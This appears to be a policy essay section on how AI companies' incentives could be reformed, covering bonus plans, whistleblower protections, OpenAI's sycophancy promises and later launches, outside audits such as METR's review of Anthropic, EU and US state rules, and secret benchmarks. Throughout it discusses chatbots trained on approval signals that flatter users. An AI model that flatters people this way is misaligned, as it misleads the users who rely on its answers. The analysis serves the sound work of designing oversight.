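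Facebook tried a broader change in February 2019, when it announced that progress on social issues would count towards employees' bonuses. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg still chose to protect the company's engagement metric. The new formula hardly affected him, because he drew a salary of $1 and owned more than a tenth of the company. Executives at AI companies also hold much of their wealth in shares, so changing the bonus plan may leave their main incentive unchanged.

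After hackers broke into Microsoft's systems, the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. This shows that a board can reward something other than growth, though in this case it took a public embarrassment.

Promotions may matter more than bonuses to most staff, especially where people must ship products to be promoted. A promotion panel could give as much credit for finding a flaw that justified delaying a launch as for the launch itself. The panel would need test results, not just the objector's word, because it is hard to show that a delay was justified when the flawed model was never released.

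### Protection for people who object

An employee who spots a bad metric has little to gain by saying so. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies and found that 82 per cent of the employees named as whistleblowers had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to see, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

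AI staff have had to weigh large sums of money against the freedom to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed he would lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI released former staff from such agreements and said it wouldn't take back their vested shares. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and others signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to give staff anonymous ways to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

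Some protections now exist for employees who report problems, but they mostly concern catastrophic risks. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report such risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the October 2024 version of that policy. These protections may not cover a researcher who reports that a reward signal encourages flattery, because that may be neither a catastrophic risk nor a policy breach.

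A dissent log would suit such a case better. Anyone who worked on a model could enter an objection before launch, and whoever approved the release would have to answer it in writing. The log would take little effort to keep, and it would give outsiders records they usually lack when they try to tell an honest mistake from one distorted by incentives. A manager could still punish the objector later, so the log should accept anonymous entries, though colleagues on a small team might guess who wrote them.

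### OpenAI's promises and what followed

OpenAI's May 2025 promises are an unusually good test of whether a company will reform itself, because OpenAI has since published a lot about its models.

| Promise in May 2025 | What OpenAI has published since |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025, but no sycophancy section in the August 2026 report on ChatGPT's default models |
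| Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | A blocking alignment evaluation before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, but also a launch in August 2026 despite a worse self-harm score |
| Test behaviour more thoroughly | New tests for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025, and later tests using long simulated conversations |
| Explain the known limitations of even small updates | Safety reports that include declines as well as gains |

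OpenAI also promised to let volunteers try some models early, but only "in some cases", which makes that promise almost impossible to break.

The August 2026 launch was the hardest test of the second promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports how the updated GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad answers. In conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable answers tripled, from 3.3 per cent for the June version of its predecessor to 9.9 per cent, a statistically significant rise. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that it had seen no such increase in online experiments and would investigate why the two results differed.

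This looks close to what OpenAI had promised not to do. But the online experiments tested for harmful answers, which makes them better evidence than the clicks that misled the company in April 2025. How much they show depends on whether they were large enough to detect a rare harm. The new model also made about 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, including medical and legal ones, so a delay would have left users with worse answers to some serious questions.

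Under a strict counter-metric, the choice of baseline would have decided whether the August model could launch. The original GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, scored 83.9 per cent on the self-harm test. The August model did much better than that version but clearly worse than the June one. A rule that set the June version as the baseline in advance would have stopped the launch or forced someone to sign an exception.

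Three months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had made a similar argument. It notes that scores for emotional reliance had declined, but that the decline was not statistically significant and online experiments showed no increase in bad answers. Both points may be sound, but if a company can cite online results whenever scores on a prepared test drop, that test can't block a release by itself.

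OpenAI's mental-health tests can also miss flattery. Mowshowitz complains in *GPT 5.5* that they measure only whether the model broke a policy. A chatbot could praise someone's plan to quit a job and follow a doubtful business idea without breaking any. When OpenAI published its postmortem, Steven Adler hoped the company would build evaluations for every goal in the Model Spec, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

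The October 2026 Model Spec does not fill that gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI doesn't want its models to tell people what they want to hear, and that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI lacked a test that could stop a release.

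### Commitments at other companies

Anthropic has published both favourable and unfavourable results about its models. It reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, using tests it released publicly. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a later Anthropic study of real requests for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Publishing such figures lets outsiders track sycophancy over time, but it doesn't commit the company to hold back a model that scores worse.

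The leading companies make advance commitments about more extreme dangers. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that could change people's beliefs on a scale that causes severe harm, but not everyday flattery. These documents show that companies can write down in advance which results would make them stop.

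Such promises can also include exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust them if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. Even so, a launch rule for sycophancy with the same clause would be weakest when a competitor was attracting users with a more flattering model.

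## Reforms from outside the company

A company can relax its own launch rule whenever a rival gets ahead, so many reformers want outsiders to check what it does. An outside evaluator changes the company's incentives only if a misleading claim is likely to be discovered and to harm the company when it is. Whether both conditions hold depends on five arrangements.

| | Easy for the company | Harder to get round |
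|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The company, which can switch next year | A separate body |
| Who pays | The company | A fund that the company can't withhold |
| What the evaluator sees | The product that customers use | Training records, unreleased models and staff |
| Who edits the report | The company can rewrite or veto it | The company can correct errors and remove secrets, but the evaluator marks the gaps |
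| What follows a bad result | Nothing automatic | A correction, a delay or a fine |

Changing one row alone may achieve little. The reform that made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest changed selection, payment and checking all at once.

### Standards for evaluators

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. According to Dave and colleagues, its minimum conditions for independent evaluation cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and the recusal of people with a stake in the outcome, such as a former employee who still owns shares.

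These conditions deal with only the most obvious conflicts. A flat fee isn't contingent on the result, but an evaluator who is paid one still has a reason to be lenient if they hope to work for the same client next year. The advisers in the company-valuation experiment favoured their clients even when they were paid flat fees.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller system for the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would see training processes and governance records, interview staff and choose their own metrics. Everyone would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait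 before moving between auditing and the industry.

Most outside assessments today focus on weapons, cyberattacks and deception by models. Brundage and colleagues want audits to also cover harms such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm, so auditors could ask why a model flatters people. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

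They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the product changes. Companies sometimes change a live model before outsiders can test the new version. The flattering GPT-4o update was the default for only a few days, so a yearly audit would probably have missed it. An evaluator who automatically ran the same sycophancy test on the public model every day could have noticed the change, but only after it had reached users.

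Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would gain from greater demand for audits. The proposal draws on practice in other industries, but nobody has tested the whole system on an AI company.

### Who pays

Philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money for outside assessment.

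| Who pays | Temptation to be lenient | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The evaluator wants next year's contract | Rival evaluators can offer an easier audit |
| A pooled fund | Small, if an independent body assigns the work | The companies may control the fund |
| A public body | Governments may protect national champions | Public salaries may not attract specialists |
| Philanthropy | Small, though the evaluator still needs the company's cooperation | Grants are unpredictable |

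Having companies pay their own auditors has the worst record, as credit ratings showed. But Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one alternative, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. They consider payment by insurers, who lose money if an audit misses a risk they have covered, one promising option. That would help with harms that lead to claims, but an insurer has much less reason to care about a chatbot that convinces someone they were right in a quarrel.

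An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A shared fund would make each evaluator less dependent on any one company. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the companies would still be collectively choosing who judges them, so the fund would need a separate board to assign the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members to decide when they are.

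Cost is a weak objection to outside audits of the largest companies. A levy of 0.1 per cent on OpenAI's revenue of about $24 billion a year would raise about $24 million. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic, the deepest outside review of an AI company so far, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Even at $500,000 a year per person, that comes to about $265,000. The same audit would be a burden for a small startup, which is a reason to limit audits to the leading developers.

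Skilled people are harder to find than money for outside audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of leading models. METR has 21 to 50 staff, while the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Independent product-testing laboratories grew as manufacturers and regulators demanded their services, so a legal requirement for audits might eventually produce more auditors, though it might produce bad ones if it came too soon.

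Relying on a company's own experts to regulate it is a dangerous shortcut. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

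### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had different terms with Anthropic for two reviews in autumn 2026. On September 1, METR (2026) published an assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

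Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, equipment and internal tools, though Anthropic could still require some redactions.

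METR's largest project examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In its public August report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

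METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

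The August statement understated the acceleration but did not invent a result. Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and, as SiliconANGLE reported, the company said publicly that it was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. The statement left out how close the estimate was to two and the company's view that the speed-up might already exceed it. A number just under a limit deserves suspicion, as Gujarat's pollution reports showed, but one such number isn't enough to establish whether anyone chose the wording to avoid the threshold.

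METR could not measure the speed-up precisely either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier estimates may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Even evaluators with access to internal data could not tell which explanation was right.

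The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

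Anthropic's concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a rival could use a successful training method without paying to discover it. But the same argument would let a company hide an embarrassing reward signal. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. METR has previously read an unredacted document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes further and supports a congressional subpoena of Anthropic.

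Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's findings may have helped, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in such filings, which gave the company another reason to be careful.

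METR can still influence what Anthropic publishes, but it can't force a correction or delay a model. After reviewing the February risk report's section on automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can demand an outside review of the risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not asked for one. An auditor who checks only whether a company meets its own thresholds also can't object when the company changes them. According to the same article, Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

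In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR says other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have also provided access and free use, which makes it less dependent on any one company.

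METR published criticism and disclosed redactions, which is evidence against capture. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, so METR's main finding supported what he was already telling the public. A finding that threatened a profitable launch would be a harder test of METR's independence.

The data METR saw included metrics on reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has already shared sensitive training information with outsiders. METR did not examine whether Anthropic's reward signals encourage flattery, but an evaluator with similar access could ask which reward signals a team had considered, why it chose one, and what happened to any test with unwelcome results.

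### What current rules reach

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the choice of reward signals. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to document their training methods, main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, and some open-source models are exempt. The EU's AI Office can demand the documentation, but companies don't have to publish it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator could therefore ask how much weight a company gives to thumbs-up clicks, but the Act sets no limit on that weight.

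The EU's AI Act places further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to let independent evaluators test their models, if they can find qualified ones. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Code's list of systemic risks includes large-scale manipulation, so it could cover a model that learned to manipulate voters, but probably not everyday flattery.

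California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing that risk. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

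SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, by means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. GPT-4o's flattery may have harmed people in many separate conversations, which wouldn't meet that definition. A small update to a model's personality also might not count as a substantial modification under the law.

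New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its amended version closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an outside audit.

In September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, one of the signatories. A pledge to work with auditors doesn't by itself establish what they should examine.

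| Rule | Does it reach the choice of reward signals? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Yes, but only through documentation that regulators can demand |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Only where a signal contributes to a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | No, it covers catastrophic risk and disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it covers catastrophic risk and disclosure |
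| White House Accord | Not directly, it is a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators |

So a company could give half its reward weight to users' clicks without that choice breaking any of these rules. The states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's agreeableness are challenging behavior that none of the five rules directly limits.

### Secret questions and public procedures

Outsiders can also change incentives by improving the benchmarks that companies compete on. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a benchmark's questions and publishing its procedures. In their economic model, a question loses its power to tell models apart in proportion to how predictable it has become to developers, so a question with 60 per cent exposure keeps only 40 per cent of its power. Publishing questions therefore makes a benchmark worse, but publishing procedures makes it easier to trust.

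One proposal is a secret pool of questions that experts keep renewing, with public procedures and independent governance. Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar position in a post summarised by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Canadian institute wants evaluators to explain what a test is for and how it works, but to withhold details that could help attackers or contaminate the test.

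Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 secret questions and its maker replaces the oldest 250 every three months. If all of them leaked today, the last leaked question would be gone within a year. The maker could publish the retired questions so that outsiders could check whether they measured what the benchmark's name implied. The procedures would need to specify in advance how many attempts a model gets, how refusals count, and who decides when a question is out of date. The holdout simulation illustrates why new secret questions must also measure the abilities given in the benchmark's public description.

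A public register of every submitted variant would address selective reporting. A company would enter each variant in the register before testing it, and the leaderboard would later publish the score whether or not the company released the variant. Readers could then correct for luck. On Arena, for example, they would know to subtract about 13 points from the top score among 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. A company worried about trade secrets could register each variant under a number and keep its training methods private.

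A register also needs enforcement, as medicine shows. American law requires many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41 per cent of the trials due to report had done so on time. A leaderboard's operators could enforce a register by refusing to rank any company that withheld its results. The company could still test variants, but it would have to hire and pay the voters itself.

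Public money could correct the underinvestment that Esposito and Zhang predict. If a benchmark's maker keeps 30 per cent of the benefit and a public body pays 70 per cent of the cost, the maker also bears 30 per cent of the cost, so it will choose the ideal level of spending. The share of the benefit that a maker actually keeps is unknown, so a government would have to guess the right subsidy. Public funders may also want their own country's companies to do well, so they should not choose the benchmark's questions.

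Audits can become targets too. If an auditor checks whether a company has a sycophancy test, the company will make sure it has one, and may choose an easy one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to vary their methods and keep some of them secret. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. The sample would have to stay secret until the inspectors arrived, because auditors could otherwise prepare for it, as KPMG did using leaked inspection lists.

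### When competitors agree on a standard

Companies might find it easier to put accuracy ahead of approval if their rivals had to do the same. But competitors who agree on such a standard can break antitrust law, even if they have safety in mind. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

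Companies can also use a standard to keep a rival out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to such conduct. AI companies could face similar antitrust claims if they helped write a safety benchmark that a cheaper open model was bound to fail.

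AI companies that agree among themselves on a common pass mark for their models risk breaking antitrust law. They would run less risk if they paid into a common fund, let an independent board choose the tests, and each decided alone what to launch. Customers could then compare results, but a company could still launch a model that flatters users to win them from its rivals. Only a legislature or regulator could safely impose a common pass mark, because companies that obey a public rule haven't agreed among themselves to compete less.
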